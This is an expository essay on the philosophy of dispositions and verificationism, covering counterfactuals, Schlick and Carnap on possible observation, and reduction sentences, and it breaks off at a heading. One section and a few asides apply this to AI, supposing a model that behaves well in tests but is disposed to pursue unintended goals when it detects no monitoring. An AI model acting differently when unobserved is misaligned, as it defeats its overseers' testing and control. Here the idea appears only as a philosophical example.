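# Whether claims about dispositions that would show only in counterfactual situations can be verified, and whether they mean anything

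## What is claimed when a thing is said to have a disposition it has never shown?

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragility, solubility, flammability, courage and a bad temper are all dispositions. A thing can have a disposition without ever showing it. A wine glass that sat in a cupboard for forty years and then melted in a furnace was fragile all that time, although nothing ever struck it.

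Claims about dispositions that have never shown are common and mostly harmless, but they concern what a thing would do in circumstances that never arise. This became a serious problem in the early twentieth century, when a number of empiricist philosophers held that a sentence about the world has meaning only if observation can bear on it. If a disposition never shows, there seems to be nothing to observe. The same problem has since come up for artificial intelligence. Some researchers suspect that an AI model that has behaved well in every test would behave badly in a situation no test has covered, and it is not obvious what they are claiming or what could count against it.

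### The glass, the blow and the breaking

The *stimulus condition* of a disposition is the circumstance under which it would show itself, and the *manifestation* is the response that shows it. In McKitrick's example of a glass, from *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (1999), fragility is the disposition, striking is the stimulus condition, and shattering is the manifestation.

An object can have a disposition it never shows, as when a fragile glass never breaks. It can also show the behaviour without having the disposition, as when a steel bar breaks in a hydraulic press without being fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) makes the stronger claim that no actual behaviour ever seems necessary for an object to have the dispositions it has. Two objects with the same uneventful history on the same shelf can differ in fragility, and their behaviour then differs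 only in what they might have done. This is why the philosopher Nelson Goodman called dispositions "ethereal" in comparison with size or shape.

Ordinary disposition words are also vague about both the stimulus condition and the manifestation. Striking a glass tests whether it is fragile, but perhaps twisting or shaking it does too, and a fragile house of cards collapses without shattering. Courage can be shown in a much wider range of situations, including warfare, bankruptcy, blindness, humiliation and bereavement, which Mellor (2000) lists in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*. So the claim that a man who never met danger was brave combines several claims, and one of them could be true while another is false. It helps to specify both the stimulus and the manifestation before arguing about a disposition, as in "disposed to shatter when a hammer hits it".

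The *categorical basis* of a disposition is whatever in the thing explains that disposition. A glass breaks when struck because of the way its atoms bond and because of tiny flaws in its surface, so that structure is the categorical basis of its fragility. Much of the literature speaks instead of a causal basis, which Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, explains as a property that would join with the striking to cause the breaking. Lewis adds that different fragile things may have different bases, so the word "fragile" does not name any one structure. Philosophers still dispute whether the fragility of a particular glass is identical to its basis or is the more abstract property of having some suitable basis.

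Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that every disposition must have a basis. Suppose that the world is deterministic and someone knocks a glass. The conditions at that moment determine whether it breaks. If they determine that it does not, the glass was not fragile. If they determine that it does, then something about the glass was enough, together with the knock, to produce the breaking, and that something is the basis. The hard cases are particles such as electrons, which have charge and hence a disposition to attract and repel, but seem to have no inner parts that could explain it. For glasses, and for anything else whose behaviour depends on the arrangement of its parts, the argument seems sound. It matters here because the basis is present before anyone knocks the glass, so someone could examine it then.

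### The simple conditional analysis

What does "this glass is disposed to break when something strikes it" mean? The obvious answer is that the glass would break if something struck it. Generalised, this gives the *simple conditional analysis*:

> x is disposed to do M when S if and only if x would do M if S occurred.

The right-hand side is a *counterfactual conditional*, a statement of what would happen if some condition that does not hold did hold. Gilbert Ryle, Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted the analysis in the middle of the last century. Lewis calls it simple but false, because the stimulus may itself remove or supply the disposition. He still keeps it as a rough generalisation that most fragile things that have never been struck would break if struck. Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* is more radical and drops the stimulus condition. On her view the manifestation alone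 identifies a disposition, and a fragile vase is one that can break easily. Most of the argument over meaning and observation has still used the conditional, which works for ordinary cases such as a glass in a cupboard.

A conditional such as "if someone dropped this glass, it would break" does not imply that anyone can carry out the test. It therefore allows that a glass nobody can drop may be fragile, and Mellor finds it absurd to deny this.

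A reader who has met elementary logic may think that "if ... then" is already well understood. The textbook version, the material conditional, gets its truth value entirely from the truth values of its two parts, the *antecedent* (after "if") and the *consequent* (after "then"):

| Antecedent | Consequent | "If antecedent, then consequent" |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
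| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

If nothing has struck a glass, the antecedent "something strikes it" is false, so by this rule the whole conditional is true whatever the consequent is. It is true that the glass breaks if something strikes it, and also true that it turns into a frog if something strikes it. Worse, an anvil that nothing has struck counts as fragile, just as the glass does.

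The truth of a counterfactual must depend on something besides the truth values of its parts, so no truth table can define it. For the unstruck glass and the unstruck anvil alike, "something strikes it" and "it breaks" are both false, so both cases belong in the bottom row of the table. Yet "if something struck it, it would break" is true of the glass and false of the anvil, and one row cannot hold two values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) makes the same point with the singer Janis Joplin, who died in 1970. It is true that she would metabolise food if she were alive today, but false (given her views on consumerism) that she would drive a Mercedes-Benz.

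The usual proposal, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, is that it depends on other possible situations. A counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in all the situations most similar to the actual one in which its antecedent holds. To evaluate the claim about the glass, one considers situations that are as they actually are except that a hammer comes down on it, along with whatever small changes this requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the 2025 revision of its entry on counterfactuals, gives examples of what to leave out when the supposition is that someone drops the glass: situations in which bubble wrap suddenly materialises around it, or in which a wizard makes it indestructible. Those are possible in some sense, but they are too far from actuality to count. Lewis's own version is a little more careful, since there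 may be no *most* similar situations, only an endless series of ever closer ones. Writing A for the antecedent and C for the consequent, he counts the conditional as true if some situation with both A and C is closer to actuality than any situation with A and without C. (It is also true, trivially, if A is impossible.)

One attraction of this account is that it explains why adding detail to the antecedent can make a true counterfactual false. If someone struck this match, it would light, but if someone struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not. Both claims can be true because the nearest situations in which someone strikes the match contain oxygen, and those without oxygen are further away. By contrast, adding a condition to A never makes a true material conditional "if A, then C" false.

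The account depends heavily on what counts as "similar". For this purpose, a situation in which the hammer falls and the glass keeps its present structure is more similar to the actual one than a situation in which the hammer falls and the glass turns to rubber. That seems right, but it means that the verdict on the unstruck glass depends on actual facts about its structure, the laws of nature, and a judgement about which of those facts to hold fixed. The account is a theory of what makes the sentence true and does not tell anyone how to find out what happens in the nearest situations.

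### Why the unstruck glass troubled the verificationists

*Verificationism* is the view that a factual sentence has meaning only if some possible observation would bear on its truth. A. J. Ayer brought the doctrine into English philosophy in the 1930s with *Language, Truth and Logic*. In the passage that Sacramento State reproduces, he says a sentence is factually significant to someone only if that person knows which observations would lead him to accept it as true or reject it as false. Ayer wanted to rule out the claims of traditional metaphysics, such as that "the Absolute" enters into evolution and progress but is itself incapable of either, while keeping everything that scientists and ordinary people say about the world.

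*Verificationism* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes on Ayer, recounts his point that no finite series of observations could establish with certainty that "arsenic is poisonous" is true, a sentence that ascribes a disposition. He therefore required only that some observation be *relevant* to whether a sentence is true.

An unmanifested disposition is an awkward case even for the weaker demand. The most direct evidence of whether a glass is fragile is whether it breaks when struck. If it is never struck, a complete film of the glass from manufacture to furnace would look the same whether it was fragile or not. A verificationist who looked only at the glass's actual history would have to conclude that "it was fragile" and "it was not fragile" do not differ in factual content. But the same reasoning would deny factual content to much of chemistry and engineering, and to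 most of what people say about one another's characters, which are the claims the doctrine was meant to protect.

The natural reply is that the observation need only be possible. Ayer's more formal test shows how this might work. A sentence passes if, together with some further premises, it yields an observation report that those premises would not yield alone. "This glass is fragile" and "a hammer strikes it" together yield "it breaks", which does not follow from the hammer blow alone. So the claim about the glass passes, even though no hammer ever strikes it. But the test is too permissive. Isaiah Berlin noticed that "the Absolute is lazy" also passes, because with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" it yields "this is red". The reply also depends on the word "possible". To call the breaking a possible observation is to say that someone would see it if the blow fell,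 which is the kind of statement in question. Verificationists also disagreed about whether somebody must be able to make the observation or only to describe it.

### Meaning, truth value and evidence

Much confusion in this area comes from treating three questions as one: whether a claim that a thing would do M has a meaning, whether it has a truth value, and whether there is evidence for it. The example of the glass shows that these questions can have different answers.

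Suppose that a hundred glasses from the same batch as the one in the cupboard broke when inspectors dropped them on a stone floor. The claim "The glass in the cupboard would break if someone dropped it on a stone floor" then has a clear meaning, is very probably true, and is supported by good evidence, even though no one has dropped that glass.

A Roman glass might have melted in a house fire and left no fragments or record of its thickness. The sentence "It would have survived a fall of thirty centimetres onto oak" is as easy to understand as the one about the modern glass. Most people would say it is either true or false, because the glass had a definite thickness and a definite pattern of flaws. But there is no useful evidence either way, and there may never be any.

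A different trouble arises with "the glass in the cupboard would break into exactly eleven pieces if someone dropped it". Again the meaning is plain, since anyone can count pieces, but it is doubtful that anything settles whether the sentence is true. Among the most similar situations in which someone drops the glass, it lands at slightly different angles, and it may break into eleven pieces in some and nine or fourteen in others. On Lewis's truth condition, it is then false that the glass would break into exactly eleven pieces, and the same goes for any other particular number. Some philosophers prefer to say that such sentences have no truth value. Quine had much more general doubts about counterfactuals. He asked whether, if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi French, and suggested that no state of the world could decide it.

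Finally, suppose someone claims that a blow would cause a change in the glass that never leaves any trace. A verificationist would say this claim is meaningless, and if that is right, it can be neither true nor false, and there can be no evidence for it. Someone who rejects verificationism may think the claim is meaningful but idle.

Verificationism ties meaning to *possible* observation rather than to the evidence people have. The claim about the Roman glass is therefore not a problem for verificationism, as long as some observation would have been relevant to it. Nor does a lack of evidence by itself show that a claim lacks a truth value.

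### The same claim about a trained model

A *learned system* is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters adjusted on data rather than from rules written by hand. The parameters are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the system turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a separate procedure repeatedly feeds the system examples, scores its outputs, and shifts the parameters slightly in whichever direction improves the score. The *training distribution* is the range of situations that occur in training, together with how often each occurs. After training, the same parameters also determine how the system responds to inputs unlike any it was trained on.

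Someone might make the same kind of claim about an AI model as about the glass, saying that the model has behaved well in every observed case but is disposed to behave otherwise in some case not yet observed. The stimulus condition might be the absence of any sign that people are monitoring it, and the manifestation might be the pursuit of a goal that its developers did not intend. The model's parameters, and the computation they carry out, are the natural candidate for the categorical basis.

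It is not unusual to describe a program in terms of dispositions. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, treat intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and observe that a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen. They argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, because performance does not generally carry over when the context changes. They largely assume that intelligence is a disposition rather than proving it. But if good behaviour depends on context in a similar way, then a clean record describes how a model behaves in the contexts where people have tested it, and leaves open how it would behave elsewhere.

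The phrase "in some case" can be meant in two ways, however. One person may mean that the model would pursue another goal whenever it found no sign of monitoring. This has the same form as the claim about the glass, with a definite stimulus condition and a definite manifestation. Another may mean only that there is some input, nobody knows which, on which the model would misbehave. That is an existential claim, like "there is at least one red swan", which the Notre Dame notes use to show that some meaningful sentences can't be conclusively refuted, since no finite number of white swans would rule out a red one. One bad output would prove the looser claim about the model, but ten million good outputs would not refute it. The looser claim is probably true of almost any system that accepts a wide enough variety of inputs, so it gives little reason for alarm until somebody specifies the kind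 of case and how often such cases are likely to come up.

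## Must the verifying observation be one we can make, or only one we can describe?

Verificationists asked only for a possible observation, and between 1934 and 1938 several of them argued in print about what "possible" should cover.

Anyone can describe a hammer hitting the glass in the cupboard and the glass breaking, but once a furnace has melted the glass, nobody can make this happen. A *supposable* observation is one that somebody can coherently describe, whether or not anyone could make it. A *performable* observation is one that somebody could make with the means available and without destroying or altering the thing under test. "The melted glass was fragile" is meaningful if meaning requires only a supposable observation, but not if it requires a performable one.

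The ambiguity is older than the debate of the 1930s. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, explained the content of a concept by the effects we conceive its object to have. *Pragmatism and the Verifiability Theory of Meaning* (Alston, 1955) collects Peirce's statements of this principle, which differ on this point. In one, the meaning lies in how a thing would behave under all conceivable circumstances of a given kind. In another, someone who thinks like a laboratory scientist takes an assertion to predict what will happen if an experiment "ever can be and ever is carried out in act".

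### C. I. Lewis and the route to the evidence

The Harvard pragmatist C. I. Lewis (not the David Lewis who gave the truth condition for counterfactuals) put this question to the Vienna Circle, the philosophers and scientists who had made verificationism famous. In *Experience and Meaning* (1934), he remarked that any word ending in "-able" implies conditions, and that people who called a claim "verifiable" seldom said which conditions they meant.

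His examples get steadily harder to check. He sees his watch on the table and could pick it up simply by deciding to. He thought people might some day see the far side of the moon by building a spaceship or an X-ray telescope, but nobody in 1934 could draw up a complete plan for doing so. An electron is too small for any microscope and would not stay put under a beam of light. Finally, if every mind disappeared from the universe, nobody could check whether the stars continued in their courses.

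Lewis did not think that these difficulties made the claims meaningless. He distinguished two senses of "verifiable". In the first, a claim is verifiable if we would recognise certain experiences as bearing it out, supposing that the conditions for having them could be met. In the second, we must also be able to reach those experiences step by step from our actual situation. He called this "'possible experience' as conditioned by the actual". If we can't reach them, we may be unable to know whether the claim is true, because knowledge requires some assurance of truth. The claim's meaning is unaffected, since a claim can be meaningful without that assurance.

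Lewis took this further than most verificationists would have liked. I cannot feel your toothache, since anything I felt would be my own experience. Lewis concluded that no experience of mine could verify that you are in pain, as distinct from behaving as if you were. Yet he thought the claim was perfectly clear, because he could imagine the pain. We can describe the fact but cannot describe ourselves observing it, so whether the claim counts as meaningful depends on which of the two a criterion of meaning requires.

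### Schlick's reply

Lewis had aimed his address partly at the Vienna Circle, and its leader, Moritz Schlick, replied in *Meaning and verification* (1936). Schlick claimed to agree with Lewis about nearly everything, but he distinguished more sharply than Lewis had between observations we can make and those we can only describe.

He starts from the difference between "verifiable" and "verified". We can verify a sentence about next week by waiting, and the sentence is not about anyone's present expectations.

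Schlick then asks what kind of possibility "verifiable" involves. He calls something *empirically possible* if it does not contradict the laws of nature. This allows more than Lewis's step-by-step route, which must also start from the actual state of the world. But we learn the laws of nature from experience, and we are never completely sure of them. For example, past experience might leave someone sure they can lift a book, fairly confident about a table, doubtful about a billiard table, and certain they cannot lift a car. Schlick argues that if meaning depended on empirical possibility, a sentence would be more or less meaningful, never simply meaningful or meaningless. We might also never find out whether a sentence had meaning, because a way of checking it could turn up after every earlier attempt had failed.

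His other argument is that nobody can begin to check a string of words without already knowing what would make it true. So the kind of possibility that meaning requires must be settled before anyone investigates the circumstances. The circumstances determine whether we can find out that a sentence is true, which is a question for scientists.

That leaves logical possibility, which Schlick equates with describability. A fact is logically possible if the sentence describing it obeys the rules that speakers have laid down for its words. "The campanile is 100 feet and 150 feet high" breaks the rules for giving heights and so describes nothing. "Rivers flow uphill" breaks no rule of English, so it is meaningful, though false. A speaker may even specify a test that would work only if light travelled faster than it does. On this view, the boundary between sense and nonsense is perfectly sharp, and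 if verifying a sentence is logically impossible, the speaker is at fault for never having said what would verify it.

The argument about lifting is the weaker of the two. It shows that our certainty about what is possible comes in degrees, not that possibility itself does. The laws of nature either permit an observation or they don't, and someone could hold that meaning depends on this while admitting that we sometimes can't tell. But the argument from order makes that position harder to defend, because people who did not know whether the laws of nature allowed a journey behind the moon still knew what they wanted to look for there.

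Schlick does not mention that his answer conflicts with his own model of good practice, Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Einstein explained what it means for two distant events to be simultaneous by describing an experiment that would establish it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach, the Circle's ally in Berlin, pointed out that Einstein rejected absolute simultaneity because no signal can travel faster than light, which is only a physical impossibility. Faster signals are easy to describe, so absolute simultaneity has a meaning by Schlick's standard. Einstein's rejection of it therefore depended on a stricter sense of "possible" than Schlick's. Reichenbach said that absolute simultaneity has no meaning for our world but might have one for another.

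### Carnap's rivers

Rudolf Carnap, another leading member of the Circle, agreed with Schlick that the sentence about rivers is verifiable, but rejected his reason, which was that it is logically possible for rivers to flow uphill. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) objected that Schlick had substituted the fact the sentence describes for the process of verifying it. For Carnap, the sentence is verifiable because people can use surveying instruments to measure which way rivers flow. That process is physically possible, even though it will never show a river flowing uphill.

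Carnap requires that we be able to make the observation, whatever it shows. His pencil is black, so no one will ever confirm that it is red, but anyone can look at it and say what would have confirmed that. The same holds for a false claim about a disposition. We can easily tap an anvil to test whether it is fragile, even though a light tap will never show that it is.

The rivers example does not settle the dispute, since Schlick and Carnap both accept the sentence. Distinguishing their views requires a fact that people can describe but could not check without breaking a law of nature. Schlick offered a possible example when he called survival after death an empirical hypothesis and said how to verify it: "Wait until you die!" Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, thinks it highly unlikely that Carnap would have agreed. He also argues that the two had different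 aims. Schlick had a theory of what a sentence's meaning consists in, while Carnap wanted a criterion for which sentences a scientific language should admit, and could assume that they meant something in a broader sense. This seems right, and it explains how each could find the other's reasoning slightly irrelevant. They never debated the question in public, because a former student murdered Schlick in 1936.

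Carnap also replaced "verifiable" with two other terms. Even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies an endless series of predictions about what further looking and chemical analysis would show, so observations can only confirm it to a higher or lower degree, never establish it once and for all. He therefore called a sentence *confirmable* if we know what would confirm it, and *testable* if we also know how to carry out the test.

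His example of a claim that is confirmable but not testable concerns a disposition. Suppose that doctors can recognise a disease but do not know how to cause it. Some patients who catch it develop a particular symptom and others do not. The doctors may then want to classify healthy people too, by whether they are disposed to develop the symptom if they catch the disease. They know that if a healthy woman caught the disease and developed the symptom, this would confirm that she had the disposition. But because they do not know how to give her the disease, they can only wait to see whether she catches it.

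In Carnap's continuation of the story, the doctors discover that every patient who showed the symptom has a certain chemical property of the blood, and that every patient who fell ill without the symptom lacks it. They can now test the claim about the healthy woman by taking a blood sample, without making her ill. Carnap adds that the blood property and the disposition are connected by a law of nature, not by logic. The doctors have learned something new about the disposition, but the meaning of the original claim about her has not changed.

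### From describing to doing

A. J. Ayer distinguished verifiability in practice from verifiability in principle in 1936, and Reichenbach distinguished three kinds of possibility in 1938. An observation is technically possible if people have the means to make it, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. Taking a reading from a thermometer at the centre of the sun is logically possible but physically impossible, because any thermometer would vaporise.

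Reichenbach set technical possibility aside as a basis for meaning because its limits are vague and change with new inventions. He credited the demand for physical possibility with much of the recent progress in physics, including the theory of the atom and Einstein's account of time. But he found it too narrow to require that direct observation be physically possible, because this would exclude sentences about the sun's interior that physicists understand. He allowed these sentences by counting indirect evidence, such as calculations based on the analysis of sunlight. He found logical possibility too tolerant, but thought that choosing between physical and logical possibility was a matter for decision, and that the important thing was to state the choice.

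These distinctions fit on one ladder, with two rungs added at the strict end.

| An observation that ... | Seeing the far side of the moon, 1936 | The same, after Luna 3 | Seeing the glass in the cupboard break under a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone can describe | yes | yes | yes |
| the laws of nature allow | yes | yes | yes |
| people have the means to make | no | yes | yes |
| people can make without altering the thing | no | yes | no |
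| someone has actually made | no | yes | no |

In the table, supposable observations begin at the top row and performable ones at the fourth. Ayer's "in practice" corresponds to the third row, and so, roughly, does Carnap's "testable", since he requires that we know how to produce the test condition but not that the thing survive it. In general, an observation that meets a strict condition also meets the looser ones. The exception is an observation that people can make but that ruins the thing they are testing, as when the inspectors dropped a hundred glasses on a stone floor.

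C. I. Lewis, Schlick and Ayer all used the far side of the moon as an example. Ayer's version was "there are mountains on the farther side of the moon", which he could not check because nobody had invented a rocket to take him there. In October 1959, the Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed the far side, making an observation that people had until then only been able to describe.

Before 1959 astronomers could argue that the moon behaves like a solid body and so must have another side, and that this side probably has mountains because the side we see does. After that they had photographs. But the sentence about mountains already had a meaning before the photographs were taken. If it had acquired one only in 1959, a person who affirmed it in 1936 would have been neither right nor wrong, the photographs could not have borne on what he said, and the people who sent the camera would have had nothing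 to find out. Dating the meaning to the first workable design for a suitable rocket raises the same problem, because the designers must already have understood what the rocket was for, and somebody must likewise have understood the sentence before any earlier date we might choose.

Schlick drew the stronger conclusion that the sentence would have been meaningful even if physics had ruled out the journey. The Luna 3 mission doesn't show whether he was right, since physics allowed the journey. The moon example counts against the view that a sentence has no meaning until we have the technology to verify it, but it leaves open whether a sentence can be meaningful if the laws of nature rule out verifying it.

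### If a description is enough

On Schlick's answer, nearly every claim about an unmanifested disposition has meaning. This includes the claims that the glass in the cupboard is fragile and that a Roman glass which melted long ago would have survived a short fall, as well as any claim about an AI model's conduct in circumstances that its testers can describe but cannot produce. A speaker need only name a stimulus condition and a manifestation that someone would recognise. The stimulus can be wildly impractical, such as dropping the glass on a planet of another star, or even physically impossible.

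The verificationists wanted to be rid of traditional metaphysics, but it is unclear whether such a generous criterion excludes anything. Schlick accepted the claim that the soul survives death as meaningful. He hesitated over a life that never ends, because infinity might make the claim meaningless, whereas Reichenbach saw no contradiction in an immortal observer who counts an infinite series. Since two careful philosophers disagreed about what can be described, the boundary is less sharp than Schlick claimed.

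Requiring only that we can describe the observation still excludes some claims. Schlick considers the suggestion that dead souls inhabit a "supercelestial space" where no one could ever perceive them. He replies that the phrase means something only if we can describe some way of reaching that space or perceiving what is in it, even if doing so is beyond human power. Claims about dispositions can fail in the same way. If someone says that a man has a cruel streak that would never come out, whatever happened to him and however closely anyone looked, the speaker has named neither a stimulus nor a manifestation. Schlick's own example of this failure is a friend who asks to go to a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England. The words are familiar, but nobody can act on the request until the friend explains what he means by "three times as blue".

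A harder case is a disposition whose stimulus condition is the absence of all observation. Suppose the claim is that the glass turns blue whenever nobody and nothing is registering its colour. We can describe a blue glass, but we cannot consistently describe observing it under that condition, because the observation would end the condition. Whether the claim passes depends on whether the criterion requires a describable fact or a describable check, which is the point on which Carnap and Schlick disagreed.

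Lewis faced the same difficulty with the stars in a universe without minds. He held that we can think of what a mind like ours would experience if, contrary to the hypothesis, there were one present. Carnap (1937), in *Testability and Meaning--Continued*, dealt with the stars in a less fanciful way. Astronomers have tested the laws of celestial mechanics very often, and those laws are quite independent of whether there are living beings. A prediction about the planets a million years from now is therefore as well supported for a lifeless universe as for an inhabited one. By the same reasoning, the claim about the blue glass has a connection with observation after all, though an unfavourable one. What we know about pigments and light gives no role to the presence of a recording device, so we have good reason to think the claim false. Carnap's treatment seems better than Lewis's, because it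 explains what the claim has to do with anything people have observed. (A claim about what an AI model would do if it found no sign of monitoring does not raise the puzzle, since a hidden observer leaves no sign.)

The describability standard excludes very little, but that is a fault only if a criterion of meaning is also supposed to rule out claims that have no support. The claim that the glass would turn into a frog if someone struck it is easy to understand, which is why we can be so confident that it is false. We need evidence to sort good claims from bad ones, and we cannot start looking for it until we have described what would count. The standard requires that description, and many vague claims about character or hidden tendencies, as people usually make them, do not provide one.

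### If someone must be able to make it

If the observation must instead be one we can make, the sentence about lunar mountains had no meaning in 1936 and has one now. A sentence could also lose its meaning. Somebody can at least examine the glass while it stands in the cupboard, but once the furnace melts it, nobody can observe it, and "it was fragile" would become meaningless. Yet melting the glass removes only our chance of finding out whether the sentence is true.

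If a person must actually have the means to verify a sentence, its meaning would also depend on who is speaking. An astronomer with a telescope and a prisoner without a window could not disagree about the moons of Jupiter, because only the astronomer's sentence would mean anything. EBSCO's *Language, Truth, and Logic by Alfred Jules Ayer*, a summary of the book, quotes Ayer's definition of what is significant "to any given person", but he had verification in principle in mind, which keeps the consequences mild. According to Uebel, Gilbert Ryle dismissed what he called "verifiability-by-me" as early as 1936, while Ayer held on to it because his theory of knowledge began from the individual's own experience.

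Requiring an observation we can actually make is less strict if "we" means a community rather than an individual. Carnap imagines a speaker who builds his language on colour words and then meets a blind man. The blind man can start from "solid", which he can establish by touch, and introduce the colour words indirectly, so that the two share one vocabulary. This deals with differences between people, but what is verifiable would still depend on the date, since a whole community can lack the rockets an observation requires.

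Requiring that the test also leave the thing unaltered would cause the most trouble for claims about dispositions. A claim about a glass's height would be meaningful, because a ruler can check it without harming the glass, but a claim that the glass is fragile would be meaningless if the only direct test were a hammer blow that might destroy it. The same would be true of the claim that a match is flammable. No one who buys matches for their flammability could accept this conclusion, and it is hard to find a verificationist who did.

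The strict standard still has some merit as a rule for what a group of investigators agrees to assert, but not as an explanation of what people understand. Carnap came to this view. He preferred to state the principle of empiricism as a proposal about the language of science, and he set out four versions of it. The strictest, complete testability, requires a known method of testing for every descriptive term and also excludes unrestricted general laws. The loosest requires only that every factual sentence be confirmable. He thought the loosest was enough and described the others as inconvenient rather than false, so a scientist could adopt one of them for his own work without imposing it on everyone else. He was similarly tolerant of "This stone is now thinking about Vienna," which members of the Circle used to call meaningless. He now preferred a language that contained the sentence and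 counted it as false.

As a working rule, requiring observations that we can actually make keeps people from filling their reports with claims they can't check. A laboratory that certifies glassware might reasonably refuse to print "would survive a fall" unless a drop test supports the claim. If a customer asks whether a particular goblet, the only one of its kind, would survive a fall from a table, the laboratory can decline to certify it, but its staff would still understand the question.

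## How can a claim be tied to observation if its own test is never run?

The laboratory's staff could measure the goblet's thickness, look for scratches and compare it with similar goblets that have broken, all without dropping it. These checks bear on the claim that it "would survive a fall" only through an assumption that connects thickness and scratches with breaking. Carnap and Ayer both tried to say what part such assumptions play in giving a sentence meaning, and both had trouble specifying which assumptions to allow.

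### The burnt match

Carnap took the word "soluble", meaning soluble in water, and supposed that we already know what it is for a body to be in water at a certain time, and to dissolve at a certain time. The obvious definition is then:

> x is soluble if and only if, at every time t, if x is in water at t, then x dissolves at t.

He tried the definition on a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before. Wood does not dissolve in water, so the match was not soluble. But the match never touched water and now never can, so "x is in water at t" is false of it at every time. Since the "if ... then" is the material conditional, the right-hand side of the definition is true of the match. The definition therefore classifies the match as soluble, for the same reason that an unstruck anvil was classified as fragile.

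A matching definition of "insoluble", as failing to dissolve whenever in water, would make the match insoluble too. Nor does it help to call a thing soluble only if it is in water at some time and dissolves then. A sugar lump that burns up in a dry kitchen would then not be soluble. Carnap concluded that no definition in terms of the test and its result would work, and he replaced the definition with what he called a *reduction sentence*:

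> For every x and every time t: if x is in water at t, then (x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t).

The parts are the same but their order is different. The test condition, "If x is in water at t", now comes first, before the word "soluble". By the part in brackets, a thing that meets this condition is soluble if it dissolves and not soluble if it does not. If a thing is never in water, the reduction sentence is true of it whether we call it soluble or not, so nothing follows about its solubility.

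| Thing | In water? | Dissolves? | By the definition | By the reduction sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sugar lump in a cup of tea | yes | yes | soluble | soluble |
| a pebble in a pond | yes | no | not soluble | not soluble |
| the burnt match | never | never | soluble | no verdict |

Anyone who adopts the reduction sentence makes a small factual assumption, that nothing stays whole in one bath and dissolves in the next. "Soluble" has no date attached to it, so such a thing would count as both soluble and not soluble.

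Carnap also allowed one test to show that a thing has a property and a different test to show that it lacks the property. For example, a man might count as brave if he faces a fire and goes in to rescue someone, and as not brave if he meets a small dog and runs away. But some men might do both, so anyone who adopts both tests is making a claim about human beings as well as explaining a word. Carnap's own example of multiple tests is electric current, which physicists can measure by the heat in the wire, the movement of a magnetic needle, or the amount of silver or hydrogen that the current separates from a solution. If these all measure the same thing, a certain movement of the needle must go with a certain amount of silver per minute. Experimenters can check this law of physics without using the word "current".

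Carnap did not count a sentence as a reduction sentence if logic or the laws of nature ruled out its test condition. His examples are a point that is "both heated and not heated" and a point lit by rays travelling at 400,000 kilometres per second, which is faster than light can go. Nothing would ever meet either condition, so the sentence would never determine whether the disposition word applies. Schlick would let a speaker specify a test that required light to travel faster than it can, but on Carnap's account nobody could explain a new disposition word by that test alone.

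### What the reduction sentence costs

Under a single reduction sentence, the burnt match no longer counts as soluble, but it does not count as insoluble either. Carnap accepted this. The reduction sentence gives the word a meaning only for cases where the test condition is met. In other cases, "neither the predicate nor its negation can be attributed", and Carnap called these other cases the word's region of indeterminateness.

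The region is very large. If "fragile" had only a reduction sentence about striking, it would apply mostly to broken glass, and the wine glass in the cupboard would be neither fragile nor not fragile. This is different from not knowing whether the glass is fragile. We don't know whether the lost Roman glass would have survived a short fall, but we think we know what we are asking. On Carnap's account, the rule for the word does not yet cover the cupboard glass, and no amount of investigation under that rule could make it do so. (Whether there is nevertheless a fact about what the glass would have done is a separate question.)

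Reduction sentences have a second drawback, which mattered more to Carnap's fellow empiricists. We can always replace a defined word with its definition, but a reduction sentence does not in general allow this. A scientist who uses "soluble" therefore can't translate everything he says back into statements about what went into water and what dissolved. Many verificationists had hoped for such a translation, and Carnap gave it up.

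Mellor's modern version of the reduction sentence avoids the gap by replacing the material conditional with a counterfactual, "if x were stressed without ceasing to be fragile it would break". This does not become automatically true, or lose its application, when nobody stresses x, so the glass in the cupboard can be fragile. The word "fragile" appears in its own explanation, but Mellor points out that we can still use the sentence to teach someone what to call fragile. This seems a better account than Carnap's of how people use the word. It would not have satisfied a verificationist in 1936, though, because he wanted to connect the counterfactual itself with observation.

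### Filling the gap with a law

Carnap's remedy was to add a law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both not soluble. People have put many other pieces of wood in water, and those pieces did not dissolve, so by the reduction sentence they are not soluble. If we accept the law, it follows that the match was not soluble either, as everyone wanted to say, even though it was never put in water.

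Some cases remain undetermined. If no sample of a substance has ever been in water, we cannot use the law about substances to determine whether it is soluble. A chemist might make a few milligrams of a new compound and lose it all in a fire before anyone put any in water. To call it soluble or insoluble, we would need a further law, perhaps one connecting solubility with molecular structure. Carnap expected scientists to gradually reduce the range of undetermined cases in this way, but he did not say that they would ever eliminate it.

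He added that scientists discover the law about substances empirically, by comparing samples that have been in water, but extend it "by convention" to things that have not. They could not have checked the law for the burnt match, because without the law the word "soluble" did not apply to it, so the law had nothing to be right or wrong about. When they apply the law to the match, they are therefore partly deciding how to use the word.

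This follows from what Carnap had already said, but it is hard to believe of the match. A chemist who says that the match was insoluble does not seem to be deciding anything. If she discovered that wood that never gets wet differs in structure from wood that does, she would withdraw her claim and think she had been mistaken. Carnap could reply that the decision is so natural that nobody notices making it, since the alternative is one law for tested things and another for untested things. That may be so. But if the only reason for calling it a convention is that the word had no prior application to dry matches, it is just as reasonable to conclude that the word did have one, and that the reduction sentence left out part of its meaning.

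### Which law?

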